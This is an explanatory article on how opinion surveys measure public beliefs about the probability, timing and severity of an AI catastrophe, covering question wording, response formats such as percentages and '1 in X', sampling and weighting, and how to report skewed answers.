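# How the public separates probability, timing and severity when judging AI catastrophe

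## What probability, timing and severity mean in a survey about AI

Pollsters now regularly ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including one that kills everyone. A belief about such a catastrophe has at least three parts: how probable a person thinks it is, when they expect it, and how bad they think it would be. A single survey question rarely measures all three, and many popular questions measure none of them cleanly. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

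Polls about AI risk can measure perceived likelihood, concern or political priority, and the results can differ widely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% put AI among their two top issues. A few months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival. These figures don't conflict, because one person can combine almost any estimate of likelihood with almost any level of concern and political priority.

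### Terms

Likelihood is the chance a respondent gives to an event, in words or as a number. The time horizon is the period a question covers, such as "in the next ten years". Severity is how much harm the event does, from dozens of deaths to the end of humanity. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of nearly all where a survey sets a threshold. In surveys that collect numerical forecasts, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

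Concern and salience describe the respondent more than the event. Concern is a person's stated worry, which may reflect probability, timing, severity or just mood. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a voter cares about.

Researchers have studied these distinctions for longer in climate opinion. In *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*, Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 315 questionnaires and separated belief, perceived threat, worry and salience. They argue that people must believe in climate change to worry about it, but can believe in it, and even expect bad consequences, without worrying. They also cite European research in which worry about climate change was more politicized than belief in its human causes. A pollster who used one to measure the other would therefore misjudge how far politics divides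 the public. They warn that answers about salience may be "costless", since respondents can call an issue important without giving up anything for it.

Human extinction from AI is also hard to judge because people can hardly experience the risk directly, a difficulty that *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern* (van der Linden, 2017) raises about climate change. Nobody has lived through an extinction, so respondents have no memory of one to draw on and may well rely on a general feeling about AI.

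Quinnipiac's interviewers asked about concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Could potentially" sets no minimum chance, so a respondent who sees a one-in-a-million risk can truthfully say "very concerned". The question also gives no date or death toll, and a threat to survival might end in extinction or in a narrow escape. A 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 US adults was more specific about the outcome, which it named as the end of the human race; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Those answers still don't show how probable people think that outcome is, or when they expect it.

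Even questions that ask for a probability can omit the time horizon. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on AI risk. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, but did not specify a period. Respondents choosing among the seven answers could therefore have been thinking about anything from the next decade to the next thousand years.

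Those seven answers are an example of a response format, the form in which people reply. A format can be a verbal scale, a percentage, or odds such as "1 in 1,000". Kestin and Soares mixed two formats by printing labels beside bands of numbers, such as "roughly a coin flip" beside 40–60%. Questions about timing come in two versions. A fixed-year question asks for the chance of an event by a given year, say 2050. A fixed-probability question asks for the year by which the chance reaches a given level, say 50%. Either kind may concern a catastrophe or a milestone on the way to one, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ from survey to survey.

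### Two people who are both "somewhat concerned"

Two people can give the same answer to a survey question about AI while disagreeing about probability, timing and severity. Suppose Ruth and Omar both tell an interviewer that they are "somewhat concerned" about AI. Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2100 AI will have caused a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, while Omar thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years.

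One way to compare them is by expected deaths, which is the chance of the event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, Ruth's belief comes to 0.30 × 0.10 × 8.2 billion, or about 246 million. Omar's comes to 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million, a third of Ruth's figure.

Her forecast covers 74 years, though, and his only ten. To put them on the same footing, assume that the risk is the same every year and call it r. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. If P is the chance of the event over the whole period, then (1 − r)^T = 1 − P, which gives

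r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For Ruth, r = 1 − 0.70^(1/74), or about 0.5% a year. For Omar, r = 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1% a year. (Dividing 30% by 74 gives 0.4%, which is too low, because a disaster in a late year counts only if the earlier years passed safely. For small chances over short periods the shortcut does no harm.)

Over the same ten years, Ruth's yearly risk adds up to a 4.7% chance, which means about 39 million expected deaths, fewer than half of Omar's.

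| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Stated concern | Somewhat concerned | Somewhat concerned |
| Likelihood | 30% | 1% |
| Time horizon | By 2100 | Within ten years |
| Severity | A tenth of humanity dies | Extinction |
| Expected deaths over the stated period | About 246 million | About 82 million |
| Constant yearly risk | About 0.5% | About 0.1% |
| Expected deaths in the first ten years | About 39 million | About 82 million |

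So which of them is more worried about AI depends on the period, and the concern question doesn't specify one. The constant risk is only a way to convert between time horizons, and few people who have thought about AI would consider it realistic. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s might put nearly all the danger in the years just after it arrives. Expected deaths are also a simplification, since they treat extinction as 8.2 billion separate losses and leave out the generations who would never be born.

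### Three tests of separation

Even when a questionnaire includes separate questions about likelihood, timing and severity, respondents may answer all three based on the same overall feeling. Researchers can check for this in three ways.

A respondent's answers should be consistent with each other. An event must be at least as likely over a longer period as over a shorter period within it, so if Ruth says 30% by 2100, she cannot consistently say 40% by 2050. Likewise, every disaster that kills at least half of humanity also kills at least a tenth, so a disaster that kills at least a tenth must be at least as likely as one that kills at least half. This check works only if one event contains the other. The definition of a global catastrophe has a five-year limit, so an extinction that took a century might not meet it, and a respondent could consistently rate extinction as more likely. Answers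 can also be consistent without separating probability, timing and severity, as when a person writes 50% in every box.

Respondents should be able to rank AI dangers differently by likelihood and by severity. Most people would presumably call mass unemployment less terrible than extinction, and many would call it more likely. If a respondent ranks the dangers in the same order both ways, a single sense of dread may be producing both rankings. One respondent's matching rankings are weak evidence of this, because that person may sincerely believe that the worst outcomes are the most likely. Sincere belief becomes a less plausible explanation when nearly everyone's rankings match across a wide mix of dangers.

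Information about one element should mainly change people's judgement of that element. Testing this requires a framing experiment, a survey in which random groups read different wording or information before answering the same questions. Suppose one group reads that a certain kind of AI accident would kill a thousand people and another reads that it would kill a million. Their severity ratings should differ. If the million-death group also rates the accident as more likely, that is spillover, a change in one judgement caused by information about another. Some spillover is reasonable. For example, a person who learns that AGI will arrive sooner than they thought has good reason to raise their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2040.

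The Harvard survey shows why the design has to isolate one element at a time. Kestin and Soares recorded an average probability of 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% after it, while agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Because the speakers covered the danger from many sides and there was no comparison group that heard something else, we can't tell from these numbers which part of the argument changed which judgement.

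### How pollsters arrive at a percentage

A pollster questions about a thousand people to describe millions, and the main choice is how to find them. In a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) uses live interviewers who call randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers. Other organisations draw random home addresses and recruit the residents into a standing panel that answers surveys online. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, often through advertisements or websites that pay for completed surveys.

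Surveys of volunteers tend to be less accurate. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online samples from 2021 with 28 facts known from official sources. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Much of the gap seems to come from "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually pick "yes". About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, against 1–2% in the probability panels. Such answers could matter a good deal when only a minority holds a belief. If 8% of a sample ticked "likely" without reading the question, and 20% of the rest sincerely thought AI extinction likely, the poll would show about 26%.

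AI has made bogus respondents a bigger problem in opt-in surveys. Pew Research Center estimated in May 2026 that a person running five AI bot accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month from these surveys, compared with about $22 on Pew's own panel. In a separate study, Pew Research Center (2026) compared three ways of catching bogus respondents: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching people to a national voter file.

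Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random selection no longer tells a reader whether a survey is accurate. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both random and non-random samples, so they have a stake in the answer. Still, low response rates give their argument some support. AP-NORC (2026), which runs a well-regarded probability panel, reported 1,165 interviews and a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for a July 2026 survey. That rate counts the losses at every stage from recruitment to interview. If the people who drop out think differently about AI from those who stay, random selection at the start does not correct the resulting bias. Pew's comparison cannot show which kind of sample is more accurate on this subject, because no official record exists of how many people truly believe in an AI catastrophe.

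Verasight also collects the answers for the poll behind the 27% figure. According to The Argument's *How our surveys work*, the firm reaches people through a mix of random text messages, random addresses and online targeting. It checks that they are registered voters and excludes anyone who finishes in under 30% of the median time.

Pollsters then apply weights, so that groups who answered too rarely count for more. The Argument gives the example of a sample that is 59% women when the electorate is 54% women. Each woman would count as 54/59, or about 0.92 of a person, and each man as 46/41, or about 1.12. Large weights are risky. In one 2016 election poll, a single participant sometimes counted as much as 30 average respondents, which badly distorted the estimate of Donald Trump's support among Black voters. Weighting also reduces precision, and the design effect measures this loss, with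 1 meaning no loss.

The margin of error shows how far a result might stray through the luck of the draw. For a share p among n respondents, with design effect d, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

For the summer 2026 survey in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sample size n was 1,320 and the design effect d was 1.67. Setting p at 0.5, where the margin of error is widest, gives a margin of about 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 without the design effect. The formula covers only sampling error. Question wording and order can also influence results, as Fox News noted under its own AI poll in April 2026, and a margin of error doesn't show that "concerned" and "likely" measure different things.

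The 27% figure is the share of voters who call extinction likely, not the probability that voters assign to it. If "likely" means anything above even odds, the same share can come from different sets of estimates. If 27 of 100 voters put the chance at 60% and the other 73 put it at 1%, the average is about 17% and the median, the answer of the person in the middle, is 1%. If the 27 say 95% and the 73 say 45%, the average is 58.5% and the median is 45%, but 27% still call extinction likely. If all 100 say 17%, the average is about the same as in the first case, but nobody calls extinction likely.

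In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave high estimates.

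## Asking how likely a catastrophe is

A survey can ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is by having them choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely", give a percentage, or fill in the blank in "1 in ___". The choice of format matters most for events that people consider rare. In one survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 750,000 times as high when people gave a percentage as when the same people filled in "1 in ___".

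### Phrases

Questions about likelihood are easy to answer in words. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination suggesting that such answers may also predict what people do better than answers on a percentage scale. The flood researchers therefore gave homeowners seven answer categories for the chance that their house would flood, though they acknowledged that people attach different meanings to the same phrase.

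Survey answers about AI show that a phrase such as "not at all likely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and 66% chose "not at all likely" for the next ten years. In June it asked 2,407 adults for a percentage chance by 2100, and the median was 15%. The longer period explains part of the gap, but 46% still chose "not at all likely", the lowest answer available, for the next fifty years in the April survey.

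We can compare answers across the two surveys if we assume that opinion barely changed between April and June, and ignore the difference between their time horizons of 50 and 77 years. The 46% who chose the lowest phrase should then match the 46% who gave the lowest numbers, which go up to nearly 15%. So some people who call extinction "not at all likely" would probably put its chance at about 10%.

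Other scales print odds beside the phrases, which fixes their meaning but can also prevent people from giving very low answers. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, and 24% put the chance of human extinction within a century at 50% or more. The scale labelled 2 in 10 a "slight possibility". Its lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance", so it couldn't distinguish people who feared a one-in-a-hundred chance from those who thought extinction impossible.

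### Percentages

A percentage has a fixed meaning if respondents understand the scale. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public estimated the chance that specific events would happen by given years. The instructions defined 0% and 100% as certainty and 50% as "equally likely as unlikely", and explained what the numbers on either side of 50% meant.

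Some evidence suggests that numbers work better than phrases when researchers can check the answers. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) compared two rating scales, a line on which people marked a point, and two numerical formats. Answers in the numerical formats were generally closest to the true probabilities. But the participants had information about those probabilities, and nobody has that for extinction.

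Percentages work poorly for very small chances because most people round to whole numbers. When 395 Americans typed their own percentages in July 2018, 34% gave a 0% chance of human extinction within fifty years and 19% gave 1%. Only 5% gave an answer between 0% and 1%. Some people who answered 0% presumably meant "impossible" and others "well under 1%", but the data don't show which.

Answers also depend on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. A respondent who doesn't know that 1 in 1,000 is 0.1% will struggle to express a belief of that size as a percentage. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, said in an interview that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000 (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential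 risks*, 2024). People get little practice with such small probabilities because most of what happens on a normal day isn't that rare.

Some researchers prefer frequencies, such as "3 out of 100". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* cites research suggesting that lay people express their beliefs more accurately in this form. Its own experiment randomly assigned people to estimate the risk of an avalanche as a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100, or a number of days out of 100. Frequencies suit avalanches because there are many slopes and days, but humanity can go extinct only once, so a respondent estimating that risk as a frequency would have to imagine a hundred copies of the world. The avalanche sliders also accepted only whole numbers, so respondents again could not choose a value between 0 and 1 in 100.

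### "1 in X"

Asking people to fill in the blank in "1 in X" lets them give a probability as low as they like, but it handles high probabilities much less well. If X must be a whole number, the only answers of 50% or more are 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so someone who thinks the chance is 80% cannot say so. Some respondents will also get the scale backwards, because a larger X means a smaller risk.

Analysts can misjudge answers given as "1 in X" by averaging the X's. If one person answers 1 in 2 and another 1 in a million, the average X is about 500,000, which makes the risk look tiny, but the average probability is about 25%.

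The format also affects how large a risk feels. People tend to perceive a probability as higher when they read it as "1 in 27" than as "37 in 1000" or "3.7%" (Pighin, 2023). If the same thing happens when people write their own numbers, the "1 in X" format should lower their estimates, because someone who wants to convey a small risk and finds 1 in 1,000 alarming will write a larger X. The Forecasting Research Institute's result was in that direction, although this effect may not explain its size.

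### The same people, asked twice

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

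The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, and both fell between the medians of the two expert groups. Karger first thought that the institute could have skipped the tournament and "just asked random people on the internet", according to Rodriguez and Harris.

The institute then questioned the same sample again in a different format. It first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

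Each ratio is the first probability multiplied by the second X, so 0.05 × 15 million gives 750,000 and 0.02 × 30 million gives 600,000. The table also shows each median as expected deaths, based on the current population of 8.2 billion.

| | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Median as "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
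| First median divided by second | 750,000 | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths, percentage answer | 410 million | 164 million |
| Expected deaths, "1 in X" answer | About 550 | About 270 |

A government that took the percentages literally would treat AI as one of the gravest dangers in the world, whereas the other answers would make AI a lower priority than preventing falls on stairs.

Both sets of numbers are hard to accept as considered judgements. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reproduces estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over a century. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is a little broader than extinction, but a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes combined would still be far below his figure for asteroids and comets alone.

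The median for AI was a similar fraction of the median for all causes in both formats, at 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in "1 in X" form. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the result suggests that people may have a steadier sense of how AI compares with other threats than of how large either risk is.

### Why the estimates fell so far

One explanation is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. People who have just read tiny probabilities for lightning deaths and future presidents may give tiny estimates themselves. The institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and Karger said that several people chose the lowest number on the new list. They may be bad at judging small chances, or they may be using the lowest number to mean "very unlikely".

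Examples don't always push estimates down. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings were probably more common and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer was around 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, but it shows that people can learn from a comparison as well as anchor on it.

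People may also save percentages for ordinary odds. They see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries. When asked for a percentage, they may write 2% to mean "very low". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

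*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China, fits this reading. The median American in those studies also put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. Yet people said the chance would have to reach about 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. If they meant 5% literally, they were treating a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying as one problem among several. Some people may well think that, but I doubt most do.

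Many respondents may also have no stable belief to report. In the July 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 participants volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. They may have made up a number on the spot, using whatever the question supplied. Yet the same participants reported a median confidence of 80, on a scale from 0 to 100, in their fifty-year estimates.

### An experiment that could separate them

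The institute's survey results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Everyone also answered in percentages first, so some respondents may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

A better design would randomly assign people to four groups, covering every combination of format and examples. Let p be a respondent's estimate. Let F be 1 for the "1 in X" format and 0 for percentages, and let E be 1 if the respondent sees rare examples and 0 if not. Then we can write the typical answer as

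log₁₀ p = a + bF + cE + dFE

Here b is the effect of the format alone, c the effect of the examples alone, and d any extra effect of having both. The logarithm counts factors of ten, so b = −3 would mean that the format made estimates a thousand times smaller. The institute compared the same people's answers at F = 0, E = 0 and at F = 1, E = 1, so it measured only the sum b + c + d, plus any effect of being asked twice. That total was about −5.9 for extinction and −5.8 for extinction from AI.

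Asking everyone again a month later, in the same format and with the same examples, would show whether individuals stick to their answers.

| Explanation | Effect of "1 in X" without examples | Effect of rare examples on percentages | Same question a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on examples | Small | Large drop | Similar answers |
| Percentages kept for ordinary odds | Large drop | Small | Similar answers |
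| No stable belief | Could be large | Could be large | Individual answers scatter widely |

A fifth group could use "1 in X" with common examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a particular number on a die. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a similar contrast, showing one group rare events in percentages and the other common events in odds. If anchoring is the main cause, the group shown common examples should give far higher estimates than the group shown rare ones.

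There is some evidence that the response format itself affects people's estimates. In three experiments on unlikely hazards, estimates differed greatly depending on whether people filled in "1 in X" or "X in 100,000", and showing them comparison risks did not weaken the effect. Examples alone are therefore unlikely to explain it, and survey writers can't rely on a list of familiar risks to make the two formats agree.

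Asking people to compare risks could test whether they mean the probabilities they give. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 2% should say it is more likely than a given person's death by lightning. If they say it is less likely, the 2% was not a literal estimate. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) describes the institute's plans to ask people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one. The institute also planned to check whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities.

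### Does the problem affect experts?

If people who answer 2% in the public survey will also answer 1 in 30 million, an expert's answer of 3% in the tournament might be just as unstable.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied to this worry in the discussion below the institute's announcement. They said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but they expected the tournament's participants to be less vulnerable to it because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public.

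That is plausible, but as another commenter pointed out, a group could be "less vulnerable" and still be strongly affected, because the original effect is nearly a factor of a million. If the "1 in X" format lowered superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI by only a factor of 1,000, their median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. A factor of 10,000 would lower the experts' median from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. According to Karger, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" format on either group as of September 2024.

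Karger described a large experiment, led by the researcher Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about low and medium probabilities. It used events whose true rates are known, so that the researchers could score the answers. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate estimates than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold. Even if one method proved best for events such as lightning deaths, which have a base rate, that wouldn't show that it works for extinction from AI, which has none. Karger suggested moving from one kind of question to the other in steps, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now.

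### Why means and medians diverge

The same answers can also produce very different headline figures depending on whether the median or the mean is reported. Greenberg (2017), in *Social science as a lens on effective charity*, presented several studies in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, estimated the chance of human extinction within fifty years. The medians ranged from 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) to 1%, while the means ranged from 11% to 18%.

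The means were high because a minority gave very high numbers. In each study, between 11% and 18% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more. Those respondents alone add at least 5.5 percentage points to the mean if they are 11% of the sample (0.11 × 50), and at least 9 if they are 18%. Low answers can't balance this out, because nobody can go below zero. If one person in a sample of 200 changes their answer from 1% to one in a billion, their estimate becomes ten million times smaller, but the mean falls by only 0.005 points.

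Careless respondents make this worse. Pew Research Center found that 8% of respondents in opt-in surveys were bogus. If that share of a sample typed random numbers between 0 and 100, they would add about four points to the mean but would usually move the median much less.

Still, the median isn't always stable. Greenberg's medians of 1% and 0.00001% came from two samples of more than 200 people who read the same wording. This is likely because opinion was split, with few people in the middle. 80,000 Hours reports that over 30% of people in Greenberg's data put the chance below 1 in 10 million. As an extreme example, suppose 101 people say 1% and 100 say 1 in 10 million. The median is 1%, but if one person switches from 1% to 1 in 10 million, it drops by a factor of 100,000.

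The answer options may have contributed to the split. Greenberg's respondents picked from a list of eighteen, six of which were below 1%. A list like that makes very small chances easy to choose and makes them look like reasonable answers. The Americans who typed their own numbers in 2018 rarely entered anything between 0% and 1%.

Estimates for AI have the same lopsided shape. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. A headline could accurately cite either the mean or the most common answer, but Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution. It also warns that people who give a probability may not fully grasp what it implies.

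Many respondents in the same survey may not have meant their percentages literally. Half of adults put the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2100 at about 15% or more, yet 68% said that in daily life they worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects. Some people who answered 15% or 20% may have meant "probably not". They could instead have believed in the danger without dwelling on it, particularly as it may be decades away, but that seems less likely because a one-in-seven chance of extinction is hard to ignore.

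### When 50% means "I don't know"

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea what will happen. On a survey they write 50%, which an analyst will read as a belief that catastrophe is as likely as not. For a rare event, that can distort the results badly. If a fifth of respondents write 50% because they don't know, they add ten points to the mean and inflate the share who appear to think the chance is at least even.

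This could have happened in Kestin and Soares's survey at the Harvard book talk. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip". The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and many of them may have thought the odds were about even, but the label would also have appealed to anyone who was unsure. Kestin and Soares list the use of bands among the possible reasons why their audience's answers were so much higher than those of AI researchers, who had typed in a number.

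In *What Number Is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (2002), Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues report that people answer 50% too often when they have to come up with a number on their own. Showing them a scale from 0% to 100% reduces the excess by making them think less in phrases like "fifty-fifty". For surveys that have already asked for a number without a scale, the paper suggests estimating how many people would have said 50% with one, then redistributing the excess 50s among the other answers. This can correct the overall distribution, but it can't show what any particular person believed.

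A visible line from 0% to 100% leaves very little space for small chances. A magnifier scale adds an enlarged view of the range from 0% to 1%. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small non-zero perceptions of chance*, tested a two-step version during the swine flu pandemic. People first marked their chance of catching the flu, and of dying from it if they did, on an ordinary line. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% then got a second question with finer options in that range. Fewer people answered 0% after this step, and the revised answers better predicted whether people intended to get vaccinated.

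That last result suggests that the finer answers reflected real differences in belief. A survey about AI could run the same check by comparing answers with, for example, willingness to sign a petition. The magnifier might also nudge people towards small numbers by drawing attention to them, as Greenberg's list may have done. In the two-step version, only people who have already given a very low answer see the magnifier, so it can't influence someone who would otherwise say 20%.

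Experimenters have also tried replacing the slider with a series of either-or choices, because they think a hundred positions overwhelm people and leave them near the middle. They report better performance on real-life tasks. A reader of Morris proposed a similar method for tiny risks. People would first choose a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down, without needing to know how often lightning kills people.

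### Choosing a format and reporting the answers

A verbal scale is probably good enough for tracking opinion over time or predicting how people will act. Pollsters need to keep the wording the same from one survey to the next, and should publish the share of respondents who chose each phrase. Nobody should convert the phrases to numbers afterwards, since "not at all likely" may cover anything from zero to 10% or more.

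Asking for a percentage is better when the answers will be used in a calculation, or to compare the public with experts who also gave percentages. The survey should show the scale, explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, allow decimals and "don't know" answers, and follow up on answers of 1% or less with finer options. It can also ask people who answer 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or are unsure.

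Asking for answers as "1 in X" makes sense only when the purpose is to distinguish among very small risks. Even then, respondents will probably find it easier to give the order of magnitude first. If the survey includes examples, they should range from common events to very rare ones, and randomly assigned groups should see different sets so that the analyst can measure how much the examples changed the answers.

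When the size of the number matters, the safest approach is to give random halves of the sample different question formats and publish both results. If the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its question only once, it would have had a median of 2% and no reason to doubt it.

Whatever the format, a report should give the median and the quartiles, along with the shares of people who answered exactly zero, above zero but below 1%, exactly 50%, and more than 50%. The mean is worth including for calculating expected harm, but it shouldn't appear alone or be presented as the typical person's view. Charts should use a logarithmic scale if many answers are small. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and a chart with a linear scale would hide most of that disagreement in a single bar.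 Zero has no logarithm, so answers of zero need a separate bar.

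## Asking when it would happen

Questions about the timing of an AI catastrophe involve two dates, the year when very capable AI arrives and the year, if any, when it causes a disaster. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people eventually, but only 22% thought it at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within fifty years. A person in the first group but not the second might expect superhuman AI soon and think it will be safe, or might fear it but not expect it before 2150. The poll can't distinguish these views because its question about intelligence had no date.

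### Catastrophe within a decade or a millennium

The simplest way to learn when people expect a catastrophe is to ask about several periods. YouGov did this in a second poll in April 2023, which asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within periods ranging from ten years to a million years. Of these respondents, 18% said it was at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand. The share who were unsure rose only from 16% to 19%, even though the next thousand years are much harder to predict than the next ten.

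Age differences were largest for the shortest period and narrowed over longer ones. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. So part of the disagreement between young and old seems to be about when extinction would come, not whether it would, which a poll asking only about the next ten years would not have shown.

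The same poll also asked, without giving a period, whether particular causes were likely to end humanity. Of the respondents, 44% said this was at least somewhat likely for AI, and 70% said so for nuclear weapons. More people therefore expected extinction from nuclear weapons alone than expected it from any cause within a thousand years. The more likely explanation is that few people had any period in mind and that naming a vivid cause made extinction seem more likely to them, although the answers would also be consistent if many people were thinking more than a thousand years ahead.

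Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, criticised YouGov's AI question for giving no date, since respondents may have been considering the very distant future. Their own Rethink Priorities poll asked 2,444 US adults about two periods. An estimated 9% of the public thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Both figures are far below YouGov's 44%, but the missing date may explain only part of the gap, because the two polls also used different wording. The comparison between 9% and 22% shows the effect of timing more clearly, because only the period changed.

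### What a consistent answer looks like

The assumption of constant risk, used above for Ruth and Omar, shows one way in which a person's answers for different periods can fit together. If P is the chance of extinction in the next ten years, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − P)^(T/10)

A 5% chance in ten years therefore becomes 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, in fifty.

| Chance in 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
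|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per decade, extinction within a thousand years is more likely than not. Yet about 30% of YouGov's respondents called extinction in that period unlikely. If they took "likely" to mean better than even odds and assumed a constant risk, their estimate would be below 0.7% per decade.

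If the risk changes over time, other patterns of answers can also be consistent. Someone who thinks humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the next few decades could give almost the same answer for fifty years as for a thousand.

The formula doesn't work for poll results such as Rethink Priorities' 9% for ten years, because that figure is a share of people rather than a probability. Applying the formula to it gives 38% for fifty years, but the formula can't predict how many people will cross the line between "slightly" and "moderately" likely. The lower actual figure of 22% therefore doesn't show that people failed to allow for the longer period.

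To see why, suppose that "moderately likely" means a chance of 20% or more, and that everyone assumes the risk is constant over time. In a group of 100 people, nine put the chance of extinction in ten years at 60% and the other 91 put it at 0.1%. Over fifty years, their estimates rise to 99% and 0.5%, so the share who call extinction moderately likely is still 9%. If the 91 had said 5%, their estimates would have risen to 23% and the share to 100%. If 13 of them had said 5% and 78 had said 0.1%, the share would have been 22%, as in the real poll. In all three cases, each person's ten-year and fifty-year estimates are consistent.

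Shares can still reveal one kind of mistake. If more people had called extinction likely within ten years than within fifty, some of them would have contradicted themselves, provided they meant the same thing by "likely" both times.

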